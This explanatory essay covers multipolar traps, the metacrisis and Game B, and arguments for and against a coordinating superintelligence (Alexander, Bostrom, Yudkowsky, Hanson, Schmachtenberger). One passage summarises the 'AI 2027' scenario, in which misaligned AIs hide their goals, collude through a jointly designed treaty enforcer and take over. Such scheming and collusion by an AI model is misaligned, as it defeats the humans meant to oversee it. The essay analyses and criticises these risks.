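# Why metacrisis and Game B thinkers reject a superintelligence that would coordinate humanity

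## Multipolar traps, the metacrisis and Game B

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several independent actors each do what competition rewards and all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Arms races are one example. Overfishing is another, because no single boat can save the fish stock by staying in harbour, so every boat goes out. Two groups of writers consider such traps among the main threats to civilization. Among the rationalists, a community around the website LessWrong and related blogs, some hope that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people could end the traps, provided it pursued what humanity wants. Writers on the "metacrisis" and members of a loose movement called Game B largely agree about the threat, but the best known of them, Daniel Schmachtenberger, rejects this solution. Much of the metacrisis and Game B material is recorded conversation,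 and views vary within both groups.

### Two rivals and a treaty

Suppose two rival states or companies, A and B, must each decide whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. The numbers stand for how well each does, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing therefore gets A one more point whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Neither has to be greedy or stupid for this to happen. A may sincerely prefer that both hold back, and may say so in public, but will still race because A controls only its own move. Game theorists call this two-player version the prisoner's dilemma.

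A promise leaves the numbers where they were. A treaty can change them. Let *q* be the probability that inspectors detect a cheat, and *F* the penalty that the cheat then pays, in the same units as the table. Racing against a partner who complies now brings 4 − *qF* on average, compared with 3 for complying. Racing against a partner who also cheats brings 1 − *qF*, compared with 0. Both comparisons tip at the same point, and holding back becomes the better choice when

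*q* × *F* > 1.

With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 5, which is more than the 4 points the cheat stood to win. With a 5% chance, it has to exceed 20. Somebody also has to enforce the penalty. If half of the exposed cheats escape it, the treaty with 20% detection needs a penalty above 10.

All this assumes that the rivals meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for racing by racing in later rounds. With these payoffs, the threat of racing forever after is enough to deter both if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But each side must be able to see what the other did, and there must be a next round. If a technology lets the first winner win for good, there is no later round in which to punish it.

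### Inside borders and between them

Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) identify the same obstacles without algebra in their podcast conversation *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*. Hagens, the host, asked whether groups that choose wise goals for their AI would lose to groups that choose narrow ones. Schmachtenberger answered that agreement is a way out of a multipolar trap, but that agreements are hard.

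His example of an agreement that works is a national forest. Logging companies may badly want the timber, but the state can forbid felling, and its monopoly of violence is stronger than any force the companies could use. In the game's terms, the legislature can set *F* as high as it likes, and *q* is high because a cleared hillside is hard to hide.

No one holds that monopoly between states. Schmachtenberger lists the results in areas ranging from the oceans and the atmosphere to synthetic biology and AI. A country that abstains loses in the short term if another goes ahead, but if all go ahead, they may all die. He adds that countries can defect secretly, which makes it hard for one party to know whether another is keeping the agreement. These problems compound each other, because weak inspection calls for a heavy penalty, which a sovereign state can refuse to accept.

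He counts one partial exception, mutually assured destruction, which he describes as a situation in which winning equals losing. Nuclear retaliation replaces the lone racer's 4 with something far worse than 3. This arrangement needs no world government, because the victim delivers the penalty. But the victim must notice the attack and be able to retaliate, and neither may be possible when a rival makes progress in a closed laboratory.

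Schmachtenberger traces the failure of restraint further back, to the plough. He asks Hagens to imagine the plough reaching a culture that reveres the buffalo and will not yoke and whip an ox. That culture goes without the extra food, grows more slowly, and eventually loses to neighbours who had no such objection. Once a technology gives an advantage in rivalry, he argues, it becomes "obligate". He says that events did not happen exactly this way anywhere, so the story illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence of how often it operated. The story does explain why he calls simply refusing technology naïve, even though the refusal may be right in itself.

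### The metacrisis

The metacrisis is the view that ecological, military, technological and social crises share underlying causes and can't be solved one by one. Schmachtenberger calls these causes "generator functions" and describes two in Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*. One is win-lose rivalry multiplied by exponentially improving technology. The other is the tendency of complicated systems, which people design and build, to displace the complex living systems underneath them and to grow more fragile until they collapse.

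In *Transcript of Episode 7* of *The Jim Rutt Show*, Rutt and Schmachtenberger give a fuller account of the rivalry argument. Schmachtenberger says that lions and gazelles are rivals too, but the savannah persists because neither side pulls far ahead. Mutations reach both species at a similar rate, and faster lions eat the slower gazelles, leaving the fast ones to breed. Human tools break that balance, since a fishing fleet can multiply its catch within a few years while the fish evolve no faster than before. Competitors copy each new tool, so they all become more powerful, and their rivalry does more harm to outsiders and shared resources on a planet that stays the same size. If that is right, averting a particular war or ecological collapse helps only briefly before the same rivalry produces another.

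The argument depends heavily on the premise that rivalry must keep doing harm as the power behind it grows. Rutt, playing what he called the cheerful skeptic, challenged this premise by proposing a more modest programme, in which liberal democracies would end money's hold on politics and charge producers the full price of the damage they do. Schmachtenberger called this formally impossible. Part of his reasoning is that profitable harms generate wealth, and wealth buys influence over the laws meant to restrain them. In the terms of the treaty, those who would have to pay *F* get a say in setting it. This is a good reason to expect enforcement to erode within states as well as between them, but it doesn't by itself show that enforcement must fail.

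Schmachtenberger has also attacked the pricing half of the programme. In *Homegrown Humans*, a 2022 podcast interview, he and Wheal discuss what a barrel of oil would cost if the price covered all the environmental damage. Schmachtenberger puts it at $10,000 to $1 million, a price at which the market for nearly everything made with oil would break down. The range is too wide to show much more than that the sum is enormous. But even if the estimate is well off, his point holds that imposing correct prices all at once would amount to creating a different economy.

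### Who the metacrisis writers are

Schmachtenberger co-founded the Consilience Project, which publishes on catastrophic risk and public reasoning, and Neurohacker Collective, a company whose podcast he used to host. He did not coin "metacrisis". Jonah Wilberg's overview, *Metacrisis*, finds the word used in roughly its present sense in a 2011 paper on innovation policy, and then from about 2015 in two academic circles that seem to have arrived at it independently. Wilberg divides the people who use it into those who locate the root of the problem in outer structures such as incentives and those who locate it in inner factors, namely culture and psychology.

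Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, belongs with the second kind. He co-founded the Consilience Project and the Civilization Research Institute with Schmachtenberger, and he sees the metacrisis as a failure in how one generation shapes the next, which shows up as crises of meaning, sense-making, capability and legitimacy. Schmachtenberger agrees that this shaping matters but doubts that improving it would be enough. As Wilberg reconstructs the worry, an AI company that adopted a wiser culture would lose its market to one that moved faster.

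Hagens worked on Wall Street before turning to energy, which led him to this subject. He describes the world economy as a "superorganism" that converts fuel and materials into growth without anyone having chosen growth as the goal. Between 2022 and 2024 he recorded an eight-part series with Schmachtenberger. The philosopher Forrest Landry is less widely known, but Schmachtenberger credits him with much of the contrast between technology and evolution that the story of the lions depends on.

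### Game B

Game B developed alongside this work and involves several of the same people. Its founders were Jordan Hall and Jim Rutt, a businessman and former chair of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. According to the episode notes of Denizen, a podcast on which both appeared, the movement began with a series of meetings and a plan for a political party, the Emancipation Party. The original group later dissolved, and its members took the ideas into separate projects, a phase they called "spore mode". In *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building*, Lydia Laurenson remembers a loose subculture that took her in immediately in 2013, and whose conversations were so abstract that they exasperated her.

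The movement's own definitions make her complaint easy to understand. Jonathan Rowson quotes several from the Game B wiki in *howdy on the other side*, an obituary of Rutt, who died in May 2026. In these definitions, Game B is a search for a form of civilization not based on rivalry, and "Game A" is the present civilization, whose rivalries and imbalances of power produce existential risk. The wiki's contributors deny that Game B is an ideology and admit that they can describe how they work more clearly than what they are working toward.

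One definition, precise enough to test, counts as Game B any cooperative system that can outcompete exploitative ones through its appeal and voluntary participation. P2P Foundation's *Jordan Hall on the Emergence of the Game B of Universal Cooperation* summarizes a November 2019 conversation between Hall and Rutt that also covered competitive advantage over Game A. The treaty in the game above works by making racing worse, whereas Game B would have to make cooperation better. Suppose it succeeded, and two rivals who both held back got 5 each instead of 3. Holding back would then be the best reply to a rival who holds back, so the temptation to cheat a cooperator would be gone. But the fear of being the only cooperator would remain, because holding back against a rival who races would still bring 0, where racing brings 1.

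Schmachtenberger illustrated what members have in mind on the podcast Future Thinkers, where he imagined a town voting on a bridge that would shorten the drive to work but kill the local owls. Whichever side wins, the vote leaves the commuters and the owls' defenders angrier with each other. Nobody has asked whether the bridge could be built a short distance away, or whether most of the traffic comes from one company that could move its offices. He wants institutions that look for such solutions before anyone votes. It is harder to say how they would deal with someone who profits from the conflict and doesn't want it solved.

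### Moloch, and what divides the two camps

Both camps use the name Moloch for the forces that produce multipolar traps. Scott Alexander personified these forces as Moloch, a figure he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay on his blog *Slate Star Codex*. They lead people to build a world none of them wants through steps that each seem sensible. Wilberg thinks the essay probably shaped Schmachtenberger's outlook, and credits Alexander with popularizing the phrase "multipolar trap". Schmachtenberger was using the name in a video by 2020. In *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a conversation from a video series about the "God of unhealthy competition", Schmachtenberger and Boeree discuss the "Moloch framework" first and the metacrisis immediately after.

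It is unclear how much the shared name explains. Wilberg (2025), in the slides *Metacrisis and AI governance*, denies that Alexander's fourteen examples have a common dynamic and distinguishes perverse incentives, races, and evolutionary selection, which can operate together in one system. The distinction matters for the remedy because inspectors and penalties can address a race, where each party would gladly stop if the others did, but they fit selection less well. In the story of the plough, the farmers multiply and the hunters dwindle, but nobody needs to be waiting for an agreement, and the farmers may be content with the result. An authority that wanted to stop that would have a much larger job than policing a treaty, because it would have to decide which ways of life deserve protection.

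Alexander's essay also looks to a superintelligence devoted to human values as the power that could finally defeat Moloch. The condition on *q* and *F* shows why this is attractive. States can meet it at home because they can monitor and punish, but they seldom meet it abroad because no authority stands above them. A sufficiently capable AI might detect almost every violation and impose whatever penalty the agreement required. It would make possible what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency. Schmachtenberger also wants to end the traps, but he rejects having one very capable AI supply the missing enforcement. He is looking for a "third attractor", a stable future that is neither catastrophe nor centralized tyranny.

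## How an aligned superintelligence is meant to end the traps

The best-known argument for an aligned superintelligence, the solution Schmachtenberger rejects, is in Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander first argues that unchecked competition will eventually deprive people of everything they care about, and that the usual defences against it are weakening. He then turns to a superintelligence with human values as the only defence he expects to last.

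### Why competition would use up everything else

Most of his fourteen examples follow one pattern. People or companies compete for something, such as profit or territory, and they get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take it prosper and those who refuse drop out. Once everyone left has taken it, nobody is ahead any more, but what they gave up is gone, and the process repeats when another chance comes up.

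Alexander illustrates this with rats on an island. The first arrivals have plenty to eat and make art in their free time. Their descendants multiply until the island can feed no more of them, and from then on a sect that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer of its members. Alexander gives no numbers, but a small difference is enough. If the artists start as 99% of the population and raise 5% fewer surviving young than the full-time foragers, they fall to 1% after about 180 generations, even if no rat dislikes art.

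He then has to explain why people still have art. Part of his answer is that new technology has, by luck, given people more resources than they need to survive. The body also sets limits, since an owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Some competitions reward giving people what they want, so a coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please its American customers and offer terms that Ethiopian workers will accept. People also coordinate through laws backed by force or customs enforced by shunning.

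Alexander argues that technology weakens all these protections. If minds run on computers, they can copy themselves as fast as hardware becomes available, and the spare resources disappear. A robot that picks coffee doesn't sleep, so the limits of the body no longer protect anyone, and a plantation with the robot can ignore what the workers want. If machines eventually do every job better than people, most people will have nothing to sell and little to spend, and businesses will have no reason to serve them. Coordination works only while the coordinators hold most of the force, and a superintelligence with other goals would hold more than all of them together.

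The coffee plantation example is the most convincing part of this argument because it assumes only a machine that is cheaper than a worker. But it shows that one protection can fail, which doesn't establish that all of them will fail completely.

A good society might try to wall itself off so that it could ban dangerous research and make markets serve people while everyone outside did neither. Alexander thinks it would then have to join the race, be overrun, or spend more and more on the wall. If the walled society grows by 2% a year and a rival that starts out equally rich grows by 3%, the rival will be about twice as rich after 70 years. Small countries do survive next to much larger ones, so falling behind isn't always fatal. Alexander's pessimism also depends on the premise that no wall can keep out every foreign army, disease, idea and product.

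Alexander doesn't trust governments to solve the problem either, since officials also compete, for votes, donations and promotion. He sees some appeal in absolute monarchy, because a monarch doesn't have to compete and so is free to do what is best for everyone, but the monarch is also free to do anything else. He describes choosing between central control and liberty as a trade-off between tyranny and the traps, and he doesn't claim to know the right balance. Real monarchs are also less free than this, because they need generals and tax collectors, who can replace them.

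Alexander takes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the idea that a machine smarter than its designers could design a still smarter one, which could then do the same. If this happened fast enough, one AI would get so far ahead that it could permanently suppress every rival. He wants that AI to be "a Gardener over the entire universe" that optimizes for human values. If several AIs improved this quickly at the same time, he would expect disaster.

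Anything that has to compete will sooner or later face the same pressure to give up what it protects, so a lasting protector has to be strong enough to have no competitors. Because nobody could correct a protector that strong, its goals have to match what people want. Alexander acknowledges the alternative, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and calls it the ultimate trap. He doesn't show that the protector has to be an AI, or that it has to oversee everything.

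### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broader than Alexander's Gardener. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives a singleton's highest agency at least two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation.

A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence that nothing else could threaten. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with nobody in charge, such as a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who else does, joining benefits even those who don't believe in it, and it may spread to everyone. He counts the code as a singleton if it is then specific enough to coordinate behaviour across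 the whole world. A Game B that had won over everyone and could prevent a relapse might also be a singleton by that standard.

Bostrom gives several reasons for wanting a good singleton, among them an end to arms races and to a scramble for space that would waste resources everyone could have shared. His evolutionary argument is closest to Alexander's. Nothing guarantees that the traits that leave the most descendants are ones anyone would want to keep, but a singleton could change which traits those are. On the rats' island, an authority could take just enough food from the foragers to cancel their 5% advantage, and the artists would then keep their share of the population indefinitely. The authority would have to reach every forager, because a single colony beyond its control would keep the advantage and start to outgrow everyone else.

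That is why the agency has to be at the highest level, and it is also what makes the idea dangerous. Bostrom says that a singleton puts all the eggs in one basket. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or show its people that life could be better, but a singleton would leave no other states to do this. He predicts that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and says the result could be good, bad or neutral. His later vulnerable world hypothesis, about technologies that could let small groups destroy civilization, gives a separate reason for wanting strong global control.

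### What people would want if they knew more

Alexander's Gardener optimizes for human values, but someone still has to specify those values for a machine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to do this without listing them. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had matured together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

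Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone trying to help him would say that in one sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this deeper wish Fred's "volition", and working it out from what Fred believes and cares about is "extrapolation". With the boxes, this only means correcting one false belief. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others. On this view, assisting with the plan does not help Fred if he would be horrified by it once his hatred had faded.

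The further the extrapolation goes, the less certain its results become, and Yudkowsky names three ways this happens. "Spread" means that a person's future wishes are hard to predict, "muddle" that they contradict each other, and "distance" that the person as they are now would struggle to understand them. The AI then looks for "coherence" among billions of people rather than a majority vote, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. For example, according to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which Yudkowsky was still amending in 2023, the AI should prevent any AI from turning people into paperclips because nearly everyone would object to that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people would disagree about them.

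Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point, not as permanent rule by machine. Its first task is to find out what humanity would like to replace it with, which might be a different AI, a constitution or something nobody has thought of. If people's extrapolated wishes were against having such a system at all, it should shut down in an orderly way. He himself preferred a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, with the details of people's lives left to them. He considered it an advantage that humanity would never hand its future to an outside god, even a kind one.

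The proposal also bears on the traps because Yudkowsky wanted to give people no reason to fight over the AI. He imagines terrorists who are writing a superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American who was also writing one. He would ignore advice to serve their religion. The best advice he might accept is to consult a wiser version of himself, and to include everyone else. Yudkowsky concludes that the terrorists should follow that advice too.

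In the two-player game from the previous section, A races partly because B might win. If A were certain that B's AI would serve everyone equally, losing the race would not hurt A. Racing would still risk the bad outcome in which both sides rush, so A would do better to hold back. But that certainty is hard to reach, because A has to believe both that B sincerely means to build such an AI and that B will succeed.

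A commenter on the Arbital article points out another difficulty. Giving every living person equal weight would drastically reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Rich people might prefer weights that reflect present influence, and others might want to include the dead or animals. It may be easier to agree on a procedure than on the result, but people can still fight over the procedure.

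The article does offer the AI's builders some protection. The AI would check the plan it drew from everyone's extrapolated wishes against those of the builders alone, which could only accept or reject the plan, not change it. If the plan was rejected, the AI would redraw it without the parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power, then repeat the check. After a second rejection, the AI would shut down safely, and the builders would rethink what to do or turn to a fallback agreed beforehand.

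Even the arithmetic of a fair compromise can go badly wrong. One way to combine wishes is to let representatives bargain, with a rule that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in this, which Yudkowsky accepted in 2023. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the future the other 99% want is good. Call that good future 1 and an empty one 0. The expected value of failing to agree is then

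0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The majority would be better off with nothing than with the lottery, so the 1% can demand the entire future in exchange for not doing harm, and the other 99% have reason to accept. Yudkowsky took this as a decisive reason to reject the random-dictator rule. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement the proposal.

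By then he no longer recommended extrapolated volition for a first attempt. According to the article, the first very capable AI should carry out one limited task that removes the immediate danger, and people might agree to try extrapolated volition afterwards. Although he did more than any other writer to specify what a benevolent ruler should want, he has since argued for stopping the development of superintelligence altogether.

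### To govern, to enforce or only to verify

People who talk about AI ending multipolar traps can have very different machines in mind. The treaty condition from the previous section, that the chance of detection *q* times the penalty *F* must exceed 1, helps distinguish them.

The makers of a governing AI align it with what humanity as a whole wants and get far enough ahead that no rival can stop it. The AI prevents anyone from building a competitor, works out what people want, perhaps by Yudkowsky's method, and changes incentives wherever competition would destroy something they value. It detects violations and sets the penalties. Because it also writes the rules, it can deal with cases like the rats, where no one is waiting for an agreement and there may be no treaty to enforce. Alexander argued for this design in 2014. Yudkowsky proposed a version in 2004, though his AI might abolish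 itself on the first day. Bostrom describes a milder form, a superintelligence that hardly anyone notices because it only maintains a few basic conditions such as security.

A treaty enforcer is an AI that rival powers jointly design to uphold terms they have negotiated. Each side checks the design for hidden loyalties. They then give the AI the means to inspect and punish, and give up any AI that could defeat it. From then on, the enforcer supplies *q* and *F*. If it can overpower all the parties, it makes the world a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if its mandate is only a few pages long.

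*AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in 2025, includes an AI of this kind, called Consensus-1, in the ending where the United States and China race. Both countries' most advanced systems are misaligned, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between the American system, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterparts. Agent-5's real mission is to make the world safe for its predecessor, Agent-4, which wants to do research and gain resources, and treats honesty and harmlessness as means to those ends. Humanity doesn't survive. The AIs cover the Earth with laboratories and datacentres, keep records of human genomes and brain scans, and breed human-like creatures that sit in offices approving of everything.

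The scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation, and because it is fiction, it can't show how likely such an outcome is. It does show where a treaty enforcer can fail even if it enforces perfectly. Two governments may believe that they are the parties to the treaty, but if their AIs design the enforcer, it will serve the AIs' interests.

Consensus-1 returns in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up scenario from the AI Futures Project in which alignment is slightly easier and the American government reacts somewhat more competently. Here it looks more like the enforcer its supporters would hope for. According to one reader's comment, it limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, leaves the rest to markets and other human arrangements, and enforces the division with robotic police. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project site,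 called it an illusion that people would remain in charge under such an arbiter. That doubt seems reasonable, since AIs would get most of the resources and people would rely on the enforcer for the rest.

A verifier checks whether parties keep an agreement and leaves any punishment to them. For example, two states promise not to train AI systems above a certain size. They let an AI they both trust examine datacentres, chips and records that neither would show to the other's inspectors, and it reports only whether each has kept its promise. Verification raises the chance of detection, *q*, without changing the penalty, *F*, which may be enough. Raising *q* from 20% to 95% lowers the level the penalty must exceed from 5 to about 1.05. Rivals can often impose a penalty that small by themselves, for instance by withdrawing their own concessions.

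An AI could also help people find agreements. Suppose a company would gain 4 from cutting down a wood and the people who live nearby would lose 6. The residents could pay the company 5 to leave the wood standing, and each side would be better off by 1. But if there are ten thousand residents, organizing the payment may cost more than it gains them, and each has an incentive to let the others pay. Software agents given their owners' preferences could do much of the negotiating at almost no cost. In 2025 Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote in favour of bargaining by AI agents. Neither these agents nor a verifier would rule anyone, so neither is a coordinating superintelligence in the sense that matters here.

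Their weakness is that they depend on what people are already willing to do. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, where the American project slows down to make its AI safe, American and Chinese diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. Both countries have been developing technology to enforce an agreement, but neither wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the technology to guarantee the other's honesty, so they do nothing. Verification also fails to deter a cheat who expects to win permanently and so escape any penalty. It can't help the artists on the rats' island either, because they have made no promises that could be verified.

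### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson thinks Alexander has not shown the danger to be large enough to justify the solution he proposes. They start from much the same picture, since Alexander borrowed from Hanson the idea that humanity is living in a "dream time" of unusual plenty. But Hanson reads the essay as a long cry of terror at the possibility that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value, and he points out that it contains neither evidence nor a theoretical proof that this will happen.

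Hanson cites the past as counter-evidence. Animals with brains have competed for at least half a billion years, and about a hundred billion people have lived. He judges that most of those lives were, on average, worth living. He also credits competition with everything that has gone right, because it replaces systems that decay. A single ruler of everything would end that competition, and he fears that it might stagnate, destroy itself or stop civilization from spreading to places it couldn't control.

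The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alexander's account also predicts that life so far would be tolerable. He thinks spare resources, physical limits and the usefulness of human workers have protected people until now. He and Hanson disagree about what happens when technology removes those protections, and half a billion years of animal life provide little evidence about that. Still, Alexander is the one proposing a drastic remedy, so it is fair to ask him for more than a plausible mechanism.

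Hanson and Alexander disagree partly about values. Hanson accepts that competition will change what our descendants care about. For example, people might communicate by text so much that most of them lose interest in music, and he doesn't find this terrible. He also expects descendants who directly value having descendants. To Alexander, a future without art or love would be a defeat even if its inhabitants were content. Predictions can't settle this disagreement, but it greatly affects how desperate a gamble on superintelligence looks.

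Other critics dispute the mechanism. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog *Nintil*, argues that Alexander's pessimism appears to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. A little goodwill can preserve some cooperation, for example between rivals who meet repeatedly. It helps less where generous people leave fewer descendants or go bankrupt, because competition then removes the goodwill too.

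Hanson accepts that the gamble could be worth taking if people were quite sure that every other path led to almost nothing of value. As a rough test, let a success be worth 1 and a failure 0, let *p* be the chance that the coordinator succeeds, and let *v* be the expected value of the future without it. The gamble is worth taking only if *p* > *v*. Alexander tries to show that *v* is close to zero. Hanson thinks it is far from zero, and he would rather work on bad situations one at a time, by testing possible solutions on a small scale and spreading those that succeed. But small trials are a poor way to learn about a technology whose first failure could leave no chance to try again.

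### What the governing design needs

The value of *p* depends on four conditions: the builders must want the right thing, succeed in building the AI, finish before anyone builds a dangerous one, and not skip the work that makes it safe. This is demanding because the traps the AI is supposed to end will still be operating while they work.

The superintelligence's goal also has to cover what matters. A list of good things would omit whatever its writers forgot, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate what people would want. The difficulty then lies in the extrapolation, and a poor rule for settling disagreements could give the future to the worst 1% of people.

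The AI must then keep that goal while it improves itself, builds successors and governs a world very different from the one it started in. Research on lock-in, in which values or regimes become fixed for a very long time, gives reasons to hope for such stability and to fear it.

Finally, nobody must be able to capture the superintelligence, either during its construction or later. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, some of the executives and officials in charge fantasize about taking over the world. A small group could write secret loyalties into the AI's rules, and it would still claim to obey everyone else. Because the superintelligence is designed to have no competitors, nobody outside the group could undo this.

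If each of these had an independent 80% chance of going right, all four would go right about 41% of the time. They are not fully independent, since a rushed project is also more likely to get the goal wrong, so the figure only illustrates how quickly the combined odds fall. By Hanson's test, a 41% chance would justify the gamble only if the future without a coordinator were worth less than 41% as much as a success. The test favors the gamble because it counts every failure as zero, and a permanent tyranny could be worse than that.

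## Why power that prevents catastrophe may produce tyranny

Schmachtenberger thinks a power strong enough to prevent catastrophe tends to become tyrannical, so he treats the risk of permanent tyranny as a flaw in the plan itself rather than as possible bad luck. In Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor*, a two-part video interview from August 2022, he describes two futures, or "attractors", that civilization is moving toward. In one, people with ever more destructive tools bring about a chaotic breakdown. In the other, governments prevent the breakdown by building oppressive systems of control. According to P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, the obvious way to prevent either outcome leads toward the other.

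### More hands on dangerous technology

The argument begins with the spread of destructive technology. In a 2023 conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger says that before the atomic bomb, nobody could destroy everything quickly. Engineered organisms and AI now belong in the same class as the bomb, and they are harder to keep in a few hands. An army can guard a weapon that only armies use, but once the technology has a commercial use, almost anyone can buy it. He gives the example of drones, which terrorists can get because people now use them for filming.

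He considers AI the extreme case because it helps with every other technology, whereas owning a nuclear weapon doesn't make anyone better at biology. An AI that helps design proteins against cancer may also help design a biological weapon, and one that makes supply chains efficient can help a saboteur find where to break them. Even developers who intend only the good use make the bad one easier for everyone else.

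A simple calculation shows why numbers matter so much. Suppose each actor able to cause a catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year, whether through malice or by accident, and that the actors behave independently. With *N* actors, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*N*.

The last column below gives the share of catastrophes the police would have to prevent to bring that chance back to 1%.

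| Actors | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Share to stop in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | none |
| 10,000 | 10% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The actors in the last row are no more malicious or careless than those in the first, but there are more of them. Risk grows with time as well as with the number of actors, and 1,000 actors have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe over a century. To stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts before they happen, police would need to know what nearly every capable person is doing.

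This argument is weakest in assuming that each actor stays as dangerous as before. Vaccines, better locks and screening of DNA orders could make attempts less likely to succeed. If they cut each actor's chance of success by a factor of 100, 100,000 actors would be no more dangerous than 1,000 used to be, and nobody would need to watch them. So the pressure toward surveillance is strong only where attack improves faster than defence. Schmachtenberger would probably answer that there are many dangerous technologies, and that just one without a good defence would bring the problem back.

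### From many powers to one

An engineered disease can spread beyond the borders where a country's police powers end. On an earlier episode of Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification (2022), Schmachtenberger said that people want global governance because of gaps like this, but fear a world government because nobody knows how to give an institution that much power and keep it from becoming corrupt. It is also hard to force countries to comply when they have nuclear weapons or make goods that everyone needs. Trying to do so may do more harm in the short term than it was supposed to prevent.

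In 2023 he applied this reasoning to a central AI. He said that AI working within present markets would find ways to make unprofitable mines profitable, so the economy would grow and so would the damage to the environment. He then imagined an advocate replying that a sufficiently capable AI could track all the harms that prices leave out and plan the economy to avoid them. In that case, he said, a centralized AI rather than the market would be running the world.

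From there he saw two possibilities. If several groups had such systems and none could control the others, they would still be in multipolar traps. If one group combined all the systems, the world would have "a central point of failure, capture, and corruption", with no checks on its power. The AI could fail by making a mistake that harms everyone at once, some party could capture it, or the people already in charge could become corrupt and start using it for themselves.

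His two possibilities aren't the only ones, because separate powers do sometimes escape their traps. In the 2022 episode he counted restrictions on smoking and on ozone-damaging chemicals as successes. He thought they were easier than the problems ahead because each involved a limited part of the economy, whereas every business uses energy and every state's military position depends on it. AI looks more like energy in this respect. But he also said that the United States and China could move the world by agreeing with each other, which would leave two powers in place. His dilemma is therefore about where the pressures lead, and he doesn't show that other outcomes are impossible.

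Limiting a central power to a narrow job, such as preventing engineered plagues, would not be enough to prevent tyranny either. To do that job, it would have to inspect any laboratory in any country, including countries with nuclear weapons, and overrule governments that refused. An institution with that much power could use it for many other purposes. Its mandate would limit it only if someone else could enforce the mandate, and by then nobody would be strong enough to do so.

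### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a similar dilemma, but he is more willing to accept global surveillance for the sake of safety. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

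Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear physics. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can produce. Bostrom imagines that it had taken only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments couldn't have removed all the glass and metal from the world. They also couldn't have kept the method secret for long, because physicists elsewhere would have discovered it. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed by extortionists, people seeking revenge and some who just wanted to see what would happen.

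Bostrom's hypothesis is that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", are willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

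Treaty enforcement based on detection and penalties doesn't work against the apocalyptic residual. A larger penalty *F* deters a company or a government that wants to survive, but not someone who expects to die in the attack. Even guaranteed detection doesn't help if it comes after the attack, so the authorities have to intervene beforehand.

Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives, though it is the gentler option. In the calculation above, halving each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe would reduce the yearly risk among 100,000 actors from 63% to 39%. But he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. Suppose a catastrophe might require anywhere from one willing person to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of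 willing people then prevents disaster only if the required number falls between the old total and the new one. Halving covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, and there are six such ranges, so the chance is about 5%.

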